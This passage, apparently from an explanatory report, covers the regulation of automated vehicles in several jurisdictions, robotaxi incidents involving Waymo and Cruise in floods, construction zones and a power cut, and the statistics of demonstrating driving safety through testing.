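| US federal law | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets conventional safety standards | The regulator investigates defects and can require recalls |
| UN regulation (not yet in force) | An authority audits the company's safety management and reviews its safety case and tests | The manufacturer monitors the system and reports safety problems |
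| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | An authority checks performance, tests, documents and safety management | The manufacturer monitors the system and reports safety problems |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government decides whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | A company answers for how the vehicle drives, and the government monitors and reports on safety |

In the United States, no federal agency approves a driverless car before it goes on sale. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an overview by the law firm Sidley, explains that manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which by law must be specific and objective. Such a rule suits brakes, because a tester can measure stopping distance on a track, but it is much harder to write one for how a car should behave on a street its designers have never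 seen.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been trying to fill the gap for years. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), the regulator asked for advice on how to define and assess the safety of automated driving. It later proposed a review programme that companies could join voluntarily, according to Covington's *NHTSA Proposes New Autonomous Vehicle Program* (2025). In February 2026 a member of Congress introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the current state-by-state rules with a federal framework. But no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

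NHTSA has much stronger powers after a vehicle is sold. It can open an investigation and require a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen note that it counts a behaviour as a defect if it can connect the behaviour with a pattern of losses. This can apply even when the software works as designed, and one recall concerned software that was programmed to roll through stop signs. NHTSA has not traditionally weighed a vehicle's overall balance of risk, so a fleet that is safer than human drivers can still face a recall. However, NHTSA usually can't establish a pattern until some losses have occurred. In 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, which helps it notice a pattern sooner.

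**United Nations.** In June 2026 a UN forum of vehicle regulators approved the first global rules for automated driving. The binding part, UN Regulation No. 185, applies to countries that approve vehicles before sale and accept one another's approvals, including Japan and the EU's members. The United Nations (2026) formally notified these countries of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the rules would take effect in about a month, which was much too early for the binding part.

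A parallel text, the global technical regulation, covers a wider group of countries that includes the United States and China. It is a template, and each country decides whether to put it into its own law. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not.

The two texts share a technical basis. They apply to systems that do all the driving within a defined ODD, even if a person must sometimes take over, so the lane-keeping camera with a supervising driver would fall outside them. Manufacturers must describe the ODD, including its roads, weather and traffic, and submit a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and real driving. Under the draft that Sidley quotes, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but the draft sets no numerical threshold. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who helped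 lead the drafting said that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

The UN rules require the system to be both free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, a stricter comparison than the average driver. It is less clear how to measure such a driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes that manufacturers explain their own method and take national differences into account, with no method considered better than another. Regulators were still reviewing the guidance in September 2026.

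National differences make mutual recognition harder to apply to driving behaviour than to parts such as brakes. Norway can reasonably accept a Japanese approval of a brake because the brake will also stop a car in Norway, but driving behaviour that is safe in Japan may not be safe there. At a drafting session in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that only receive an approved vehicle. The British representative answered that it applied only to the country that grants the approval.

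Monitoring vehicles in use could catch some problems that approval misses. Manufacturers have to investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to update their hazard analysis. The vehicle must also record data about its automated driving. A proposal for the guidance would clarify that reportable problems include performance limitations within the declared ODD, so a camera that is intact but blinded by the sun could count.

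**European Union.** The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) preceded the UN regulation and sets out how authorities should approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The current consolidated text dates from March 2026. The regulation includes performance requirements and tests, but the Commission considered these insufficient for such complex systems. Manufacturers must therefore also document that the system poses no unreasonable risk to vehicle occupants or other road users, in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. They also need a safety management system and must report on safety once the vehicles are in service. Once the UN regulation is adopted, the EU will probably add it to its approval rules.

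**United Kingdom.** Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle only if it passes a "self-driving test". Its maker must have designed it to travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. If the maker intends it only for certain places or circumstances, the government judges whether it passes in those, so the stated environment is part of the legal test.

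The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim is a positive risk balance for the whole road network, so harm that a vehicle causes without hitting anyone, for example by delaying an ambulance, could count.

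Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives, and a vehicle that travels with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform against the safety principles and publish a report every year. It can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a vehicle no longer passes the test, even if the vehicle has not changed. Ministers planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

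## What happens when the surroundings are not the ones the system was designed for?

A regulator can approve a driverless car for certain streets in certain weather, but the car may still encounter other conditions. Without a driver, the car and the company that runs it have to detect when the car is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for, and bring it to a state in which it is unlikely to do harm. This state, called a *minimal risk condition*, is usually a stop, preferably out of traffic.

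In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) points out that a "minimal risk condition", as the engineering society SAE defines it, is only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk does not have to be the lowest available, and SAE places safety outside the scope of the document that contains the definition.

### Noticing the edge

Some limits of an ODD are easy for a machine to check, while others require it to interpret what is in front of it. The table gives examples for an imaginary robotaxi that may drive on open city streets in no more than moderate rain.

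| Limit | What the car or its operator can use |
|---|---|
| Inside the service area | Satellite positioning and a map |
| No more than moderate rain | A rain sensor and the weather forecast |
| Road open to traffic | Notices of planned closures, or signs and cones that the car recognises |
| No deep water on the road | Flood warnings, or the car's own estimate of the water ahead |
| No emergency crew at work ahead | A message from the fire department, or the car's own reading of the scene |

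The car can check the first two limits with measuring instruments, which engineers can test. For the other three, unless someone has sent a warning, the car depends on learned perception, which is software trained on labelled examples to recognise things.

Such software can be wrong and still report high confidence. A typical classifier scores each class it was trained to recognize and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose its only classes are light debris, pedestrians and traffic cones, and the car approaches tape that the police have stretched across a street. The three scores are 6, 1 and 0. The usual conversion raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹ + e⁰), or 99 percent, for light debris. This figure only compares the three classes with one another, so it can be high even though the classifier has no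 class for the edge of an emergency scene.

Developers can add a monitor to detect unfamiliar inputs, a method called out-of-distribution detection and the subject of the 2025 review mentioned at the start. Many such monitors measure how far the classifier's internal representation of a scene lies from its representations of the training examples. However, training mainly preserves the features that help distinguish the known classes. If no training label depended on whether tape was lying loose or stretched between two police cars, the classifier may represent both scenes in almost the same way, and the monitor will not flag either as unusual. A monitor that works on the raw image may detect the difference, but it may also flag a new advertising poster.

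False alarms are a serious problem even for a good monitor. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar in a way that matters, and that a monitor catches 95 percent of these scenes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In a million scenes, it will raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If the car stops at every alarm, it will make about 100 unnecessary stops for each necessary one, and any of them could block a street. Developers can make the monitor less sensitive, which means it will miss more unfamiliar scenes, or have the car ask a person in a remote centre.

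The operator's staff can also reduce what the car has to handle by removing streets from the map or keeping the fleet at the depot, neither of which depends on the car's perception. But this works only for hazards that someone knows about beforehand, and passengers lose the service even if a predicted flood doesn't come.

### Driving into the water

Waymo, an Alphabet company, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph (64 km/h). According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept it away, but nobody was hurt.

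Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its cars that could drive without a human. It filed the recall on 30 April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, and told the newspaper it had found "an area of improvement" concerning flooded lanes on faster roads.

Nothing in the car had broken. The sensors detected the water, and any other car in the fleet could have responded the same way, which is why Waymo put the share of vehicles with the defect at 100 percent. ISO 21448 would class the software's response as a functional insufficiency and the flood as the triggering condition. The recall report omits what Waymo had specified for deep water, so it is unclear whether the software failed in Leveson's narrow sense. NHTSA did not need this information, because it counts dangerous behaviour, as well as broken parts, as a defect.

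Slowing down is a sensible response to a large puddle, and a sudden stop on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision. The car therefore had to estimate the water's depth, but cameras and lidar give little direct information about what lies below the surface. It also had to do so early, because a car travelling at 40 mph needs about 53 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. The software detected the water but did not establish how deep it was.

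On the day of the incident, Waymo applied an interim remedy to every affected car. It tightened its weather limits and altered its maps to keep the fleet away from fast roads that were likely to flood, but it did not report any change in how a car responds to deep water. In Jackson's terms, Waymo left the specification S unchanged and tried to make the assumption W true again. This is a legitimate way to make a system safer in operation, and much faster than rewriting the software. In its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA still told Waymo to amend its report with a description of the full remedy.

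The limits work only as well as the predictions behind them. Another Waymo car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company paused its service there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo also paused service in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in May, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*.

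In San Francisco the cars had the opposite problem. During heavy rain on 18 November 2026, one blocked a flooded intersection beside the Panhandle park, and another stood disabled in the water on Bayshore Boulevard. A third idled in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside. A car that stops at the edge of deep water is in less danger than one that drives in, but traffic still has to get round it. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m.

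Five days later, with more storms and unusually high tides in the forecast, Waymo shut down at 4 a.m. without waiting for the rain, after several days of talks with the city. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company as writing, "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads." Waymo had also stopped in December 2025 in response to an official flash flood warning, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported. A National Weather Service warning is a good boundary for an ODD because nobody has to judge the depth of a puddle to apply it, but it also takes every car off the road, even where the streets are dry, as on the hills.

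### Closed freeways

Roadworks can put a stretch of road outside the ODD overnight. In April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones six times, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. Waymo pulled its cars off the freeways again and recalled 3,871 cars in June.

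NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's explanation for the Bay Area entries: the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If the software did not recognise the zone, the car could not detect that it had left its ODD. If it recognised the cones but gave priority to something else, perhaps a vehicle coming up fast behind, better perception would not have helped. Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, remembered signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

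The Phoenix closures should have been the easier problem because they were planned. The people responsible for the road knew about them before any car arrived, and an operator with the same information could have closed the ramps on its own map. In response, Waymo set out to identify planned closures better and arranged for more remote help. It also changed the software so that the cars would recognise construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority, and slow down if they might be in one. Unlike the interim remedy for floods, these measures changed both the machine and its surroundings. Waymo began to return to the freeways on 25 June.

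In November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways from 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway service everywhere. The company said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions.

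Three entries do not show whether the June software made such mistakes rarer, because that depends on how many closures the cars handled correctly. But people who work on foot behind a line of cones rely on nobody driving through at speed, and only luck kept the seven entries in one day in May from injuring any of them. The cars again had no reported breakdown. The DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit, as Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and did not require any part to be replaced. It made the ODD smaller and wants evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before enlarging it again.

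### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

Detecting a problem helps little if the response makes it worse. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. The engineering firm Exponent investigated for Cruise, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of the firm's report. Koopman reconstructed the sequence of events from that report and a law firm's review of Cruise's conduct.

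| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
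| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded state, in which it slows to a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

People disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided the first impact. Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. Koopman, citing Exponent's analysis, replies that the car would have missed her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent also reports that most drivers need up to 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard directly ahead, and about two to three seconds for an unexpected one at night. A person who reacted only when she entered the lane would therefore almost certainly have hit her too, but a person who had just watched the Nissan hit her might have started braking earlier. The Cruise software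 tracked her and the Nissan and predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they would collide.

The second movement is harder to defend. After a collision, Cruise's software estimated which side of the car had been hit and chose a response accordingly. The pedestrian was so close that the car's body partly hid her from the lidar, and the software wrongly recorded a side impact. For a side impact, Cruise had programmed the car to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The map also contributed because it did not show that the car was already in that lane.

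According to Exponent, the pull-over is meant to reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. This is good practice after an ordinary scrape along the door, because a car standing in a traffic lane at night may cause a second crash. Here the manoeuvre was dangerous because a person was trapped beneath the car and the software did not recognise her there, even though a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

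Cruise had prepared carefully for breakdowns. It ranked them in five degraded states, each with its own response:

- With a harmless fault, the car could finish its shift.
- With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it could finish the trip and return for repair.
- With a fault that threatened its ability to drive, it would pull over and wait for collection.
- If it lost part of its main driving function, it would slow gradually and steer out of high-risk places such as intersections.
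- If it lost the whole function, it would stop quickly in its lane.

All five concern the condition of the car, and Exponent found that none applied just before the crash. A front camera had needed recalibrating that morning, but technicians had recalibrated and tested it. So the car was undamaged and had its full driving ability when it pulled over.

The car's protection against breakdowns finally stopped it. The left front wheel began to spin because the pedestrian's body was holding the car back. The software detected that the car could not move properly and stopped it, still without recognising that anyone was trapped. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

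According to Koopman, Exponent identified no hardware or software failure as the source of the accident. This is true in a narrow sense, but the case is a less clear example of failure without a fault than the San Antonio flood. A map with a wrong lane is faulty by any ordinary definition, and recording a frontal impact as a side impact is at least an error. Cruise regarded the map as a contributing factor and the misread impact as the reason the car pulled over. Koopman thinks any such system must cope with map mistakes, since there will always be some. Exponent decided that the interactions were too complex for a single root cause.

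NHTSA reported that Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without permission from Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona. They connected to the car within five seconds, but it had started to move again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

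### Waiting for permission

On 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars caused a traffic jam in San Francisco when they waited for permission to proceed during a power cut. A fire at an electrical substation had cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Some Waymo cars stopped before the intersections and did not cross. Others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve round them.

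Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company's cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some cars stood still while they waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks early on, "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

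A hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each asking for help once every eight hours, makes 100 requests an hour. Ten remote workers who need a minute for each request can answer 600 an hour. If a power cut makes each car ask once an hour, the workers receive 800 requests an hour but can still answer only 600. After an hour, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 20 minutes to reach the front of the queue. The fleet now obstructs traffic, even though every car is following a cautious rule.

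The calculation for normal times assumes that the cars need help at different moments. A power cut makes them all need it at once, much as both of Ariane 5's guidance units shut down because of the same unforeseen number. It can also disconnect the cars from that help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention lost connections, so it is unclear how much the network failures contributed.

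The city reviewed the consequences at a hearing on 2 March 2026. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. Axios put the company's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, so either that estimate was too low or the authority counted some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. The cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

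The main failure that day was in the electricity supply, which was not part of Waymo's system. According to Waymo, the cars behaved as designed. The remote assistance service did not keep up, but whether that counts as a failure depends on the load it was meant to handle. Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to tell city supervisors, who had asked, how many remote workers it had for each car.

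Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also set up a system for prioritizing operational problems and gave the dispatchers on its emergency hotline more training. Fewer requests should shorten the queues, but they also leave more decisions to the software. That was the weakness of Cruise's design, though the two situations are very different. A car at a dark intersection needs to decide when to take its turn, while a car that has just hit someone can usually wait for a human. A company can reasonably require human permission after a collision but not at a dark intersection, provided the car can detect which situation it is in.

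### In the way of the fire engine

The ambulance that lost 40 minutes is one case in a longer history of robotaxi interference. The San Francisco fire department counted 55 incidents early on, and later 74. Partly because of such incidents, Cruise's relations with the city were tense before the dragging. One of Cruise's cars had collided with a fire engine a week after the state expanded the company's permission to charge for rides, and the DMV asked Cruise to run fewer cars.

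Such counts probably miss many incidents. A paper from the California State Assembly quotes an estimate that the reported unplanned stops in the city were only a fraction of the total. Most of the reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many who did notice would not have thought to call the emergency number. The reported stops were concentrated downtown and on streets with public transport or cycle routes, where a stationary car gets in more people's way. This evidence doesn't show whether interference per mile has risen or fallen since then, because the later incidents come from hearings and news reports rather than a continuous count by one department.

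Crash statistics cannot show whether a self-driving car is safe in surroundings it was not designed for. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have in the same areas, but that comparison does not count a car that delays an ambulance without hitting anything. The car may be working as intended, since its designers may have wanted it to stop when it cannot interpret a scene. Human drivers block fire engines too, but a firefighter can shout at a human driver to move.

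At the March hearing, Waymo and the city agreed that they had come to rely too much on police and firefighters to remove stranded robotaxis. Officials also complained that the company was slow to answer them and took almost an hour in one case. New state rules address both complaints. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue notices to a company when its cars break traffic laws, and the company can lose its permit for repeated or severe violations, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Companies have 30 seconds to answer calls from emergency officials. An official can also mark off an area electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

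This power lets a fire officer change the ODD during an emergency. The cars no longer have to work out what yellow tape or a hose across the road means, which is the task learned perception is worst equipped for. The method still needs a working network, a company that answers, and cars that can move, and San Francisco was short of all three for part of the evening of the power cut. It also needs an official with time to send the order. The highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 were slowing traffic from their moving vehicles, and a robotaxi behind them had to recognise this from the way they drove.

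## Can testing show that a system will be safe where it operates?

Waymo reported that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. California barred the cars from its freeways a few months later. Waymo had driven only a limited distance on freeways, and a good record on city streets is weak evidence of how safely a car will drive in a lane where road crews work beside fast traffic. An accident rate depends on both the machine and the conditions in which it ran, so it can change when either of them changes.

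### One car, several accident rates

Suppose that a driverless car causes one harmful event in every 10 million miles on dry roads and one in every 100,000 miles in heavy rain. Its overall rate depends on how much of its driving it does in each:

overall rate = p₁·r₁ + p₂·r₂ + … + pₙ·rₙ

Each p is the share of the car's miles driven in one condition, and the r beside it is the rate of harmful events in that condition.

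| Share of miles in heavy rain | Events on dry roads | Events in heavy rain | Total per 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 10.00 | 10.90 |

With 10 percent rain instead of 1 percent, the total is about 5.5 times as high. A company that tested in a dry city and then opened in a wet one could see this increase with the same car and no new faults.

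The formula can also make a worse car look better. Suppose a rival's car is twice as dangerous as the first company's in both kinds of weather, but the rival keeps its fleet in the depot whenever it rains hard. The rival will have 2 harmful events per 10 million miles, while the first company, which drives 10 percent of its miles in heavy rain, will have 10.9. The rival's service is therefore safer for someone who wants a ride today, even though its software would be the worse choice for a rainy city.

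Software engineers call the mix of conditions a system meets in use its *operational profile*. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) treat software reliability as a "user-centred property" because it depends on what people do with the software. They estimate how likely a classifier is to get an input wrong when inputs are drawn at random in the proportions it will meet in use.

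They also separate this kind of testing, which estimates how a system will perform, from testing that looks for bugs, where the tester picks difficult cases on purpose. If she stages 1,000 encounters with low sun and the car misreads the lane in 50 of them, she has learned a lot about how the car handles low sun. But the car will not misread the lane 5 percent of the time on the road, since the sun is rarely that low. To predict how often low sun will cause the error there, she also has to find out how often the car will encounter it.

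### How far without a death?

Even if conditions never change, a tester may have to drive a very long way to learn anything about rare events. Suppose that deaths occur independently at an average rate of λ per mile. The number of deaths in m miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and the probability of no deaths is e^(−λm).

The tester wants to show that the car's true rate is below some limit λ. If the true rate were λ or higher, the probability of driving m miles without a death would be at most e^(−λm). She therefore drives until this probability has fallen to 1 − C, where C is the confidence she wants. Solving e^(−λm) = 1 − C for the distance gives:

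m = −ln(1 − C)/λ

For 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the tester needs about three times the average distance between deaths at the limiting rate. US roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), so she must drive about 272 million miles without a death to show that her car does better. FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), citing NHTSA's figures, gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the distance to 294 million miles. The required distance grows as human driving gets safer, which makes it harder to show that a machine is safer still.

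Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this calculation well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the death rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they arrived at 275 million miles, which would have taken a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before putting their cars into service.

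The time needed to accumulate enough miles is less of an obstacle than it was in 2016. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift (2026)* reports that Waymo's fleet had driven 170.7 million driverless miles in its four main markets by the end of 2025. By the end of June 2026, the total in those markets was 262.7 million, an increase of 92 million in six months. At that pace, the fleet would cover 272 million miles in about a year and a half.

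But the calculation assumes that no deaths occur. If one does, even in a crash that the car did nothing to cause, the required distance grows to about 431 million miles. A car exactly twice as safe as the average has only a 22 percent chance of passing the test by driving 272 million miles without a death.

Estimating the death rate takes many more miles than showing that it lies below a limit. The relative uncertainty in a count shrinks with the square root of the count, so estimating the rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would require 8.8 billion miles at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet would need another 48 years to drive that far at its pace in early 2026, and letting deaths accumulate for the sake of a more precise estimate would be hard to justify.

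More frequent harms are easier to study. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers are involved in about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. A fleet could show that it does better by driving only 14 million miles without such a crash. A developer can therefore find out whether its cars injure fewer people years before it can tell whether they kill fewer.

Testers can also reduce the driving required by choosing their conditions. To show that the car in the rain example has no more than one harmful event per 100,000 miles of heavy rain, they need 300,000 miles in heavy rain without one. Ordinary driving would take 30 million miles to include that many, because only 1 percent of it is in heavy rain. Testers can avoid the extra miles by sending the cars out only when it rains heavily, then use the exposure formula to combine the result with the one for dry roads.

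Simulation can test a system in more near-fatal situations than anyone could collect on the road within a reasonable time. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put their own software into the simulated scenes. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. However, these were crashes of the kind that human drivers cause, so they did not include software failures such as a car dragging someone because it recorded a frontal impact as a side impact.

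### Many hazards, each of them rare

Testing condition by condition works only for the conditions the tester has listed, and most of the heavy-tailed hazards that worry Koopman and Widen are not on that list. In the earlier example, a car with 1,000 such hazards was hardly safer after 10 million kilometres of testing and repairs.

Another hypothetical car starts out just as dangerous but has only ten weaknesses, each of which matters once in a million kilometres. Its developers also test it for 10 million kilometres and fix whatever they find.

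This car encounters each of its ten hazards about ten times. The testers have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing any particular one, so the repairs remove practically all of the danger. The car with 1,000 hazards has just as many encounters during its test, but nearly all of them involve different hazards. Its developers write nearly ten times as many fixes but reduce the danger by less than a tenth.

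The testers can at least find out which kind of car they have. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how much a sample has missed. To estimate the rate of problems not yet seen, the testers divide the number of problems that turned up exactly once by the distance driven. For the car with 1,000 hazards, that is about 90 problems in 10 million kilometres, or one for every 110,000 kilometres, which is close to the true rate. For the car with ten, the estimate is almost certainly zero, because every problem has come up several times.

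So a developer whose cars keep running into new kinds of problems has good evidence that there are more to come, even without knowing what they are. But the estimate requires a record of every problem. If a car fails to recognise a construction worker in yellow clothing but happens to pass at a safe distance, the log may not record the failure.

The comparison is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that every weakness needs its own repair. A car that brakes for any large object in its lane, whether or not it can classify the object, may handle hundreds of rare hazards that its developers never thought of. Human drivers rely on similar general abilities when they meet something new. Developers can look for evidence of how much such general rules shorten the long list of hazards by tracking the rate of new surprises from year to year.

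### New software and new places

All these calculations assume that one version of the system drives all the miles. In practice, developers change the software repeatedly. If a fleet that drives as much as Waymo's did in early 2026 gets a new version every six weeks, each version covers about 21 million miles. That is enough to test a claim about serious injuries, but only a thirteenth of the miles needed to test a claim about deaths.

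A strict tester would restart the count of test miles after every update. This seems excessive for a change to the passenger's display, but quite reasonable for a change to how the car predicts what other people will do. Developers mostly assume that a new version is at least as good as the old one, and they support this assumption with simulations and tests of the new version. The miles driven by the old version are then evidence about the new one only to the extent that the assumption is right.

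Waymo pools the miles from nearly all its software releases. It argues that splitting them up would leave too little data for each version, that the newest miles make up most of the total, and that researchers have long pooled data this way, even across manufacturers, to study features like automatic emergency braking. These are fair reasons for using the pooled figure to judge the technology as a whole, but the figure doesn't measure the safety of the particular version a passenger will ride with.

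Moving to a new city changes the shares in the exposure formula and can add conditions that the fleet has never met. The effect is hard to predict. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, on benchmarks that Waymo adjusts for the districts its cars use. Waymo's own cars have fewer in San Francisco (0.67) than in Los Angeles (0.86). The human record in a city therefore seems a poor guide to how Waymo's cars will do there. None of Waymo's current cities gets much snow, so its data provide no estimate of how often the cars would crash in it.

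In an older example from medicine, a system passed its tests but was then used in places that did not suit it. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage is not treated in time. Google developed software that looks for this damage in photographs of the eye, and it was more than 90 percent accurate in tests on stored photographs. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described what happened when 11 clinics in Thailand began to use the software.

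In the first six months, nurses submitted 1,838 images, and the software rejected 21 percent of them as too poor to grade. Its designers intended it to reject such images, because a wrong verdict on a blurred picture could lead to someone losing their sight. But only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could make completely dark, and photographs taken in brighter rooms were worse. Patients whose pictures the software rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, sometimes on another day, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

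In a more encouraging later trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The software found 91 percent of sight-threatening cases, against 85 percent for the retina specialists who reviewed the same images, with about the same rate of false alarms. The software therefore remained accurate in real clinics, and tests on stored photographs had given a fair idea of that accuracy. But Google could not have learned from those photographs about conditions in the clinics, such as whether one in Pathum Thani had curtains.

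### Waymo's crash record

Data from real use have a great advantage over designed tests because they include hazards nobody thought of, in the proportions in which they really occur. If a fleet drives long enough in the relevant conditions, it will encounter these hazards, and the harm they cause will count towards the total.

Waymo has by far the largest record of this kind that outsiders can examine. It covers the company's driverless miles to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

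| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

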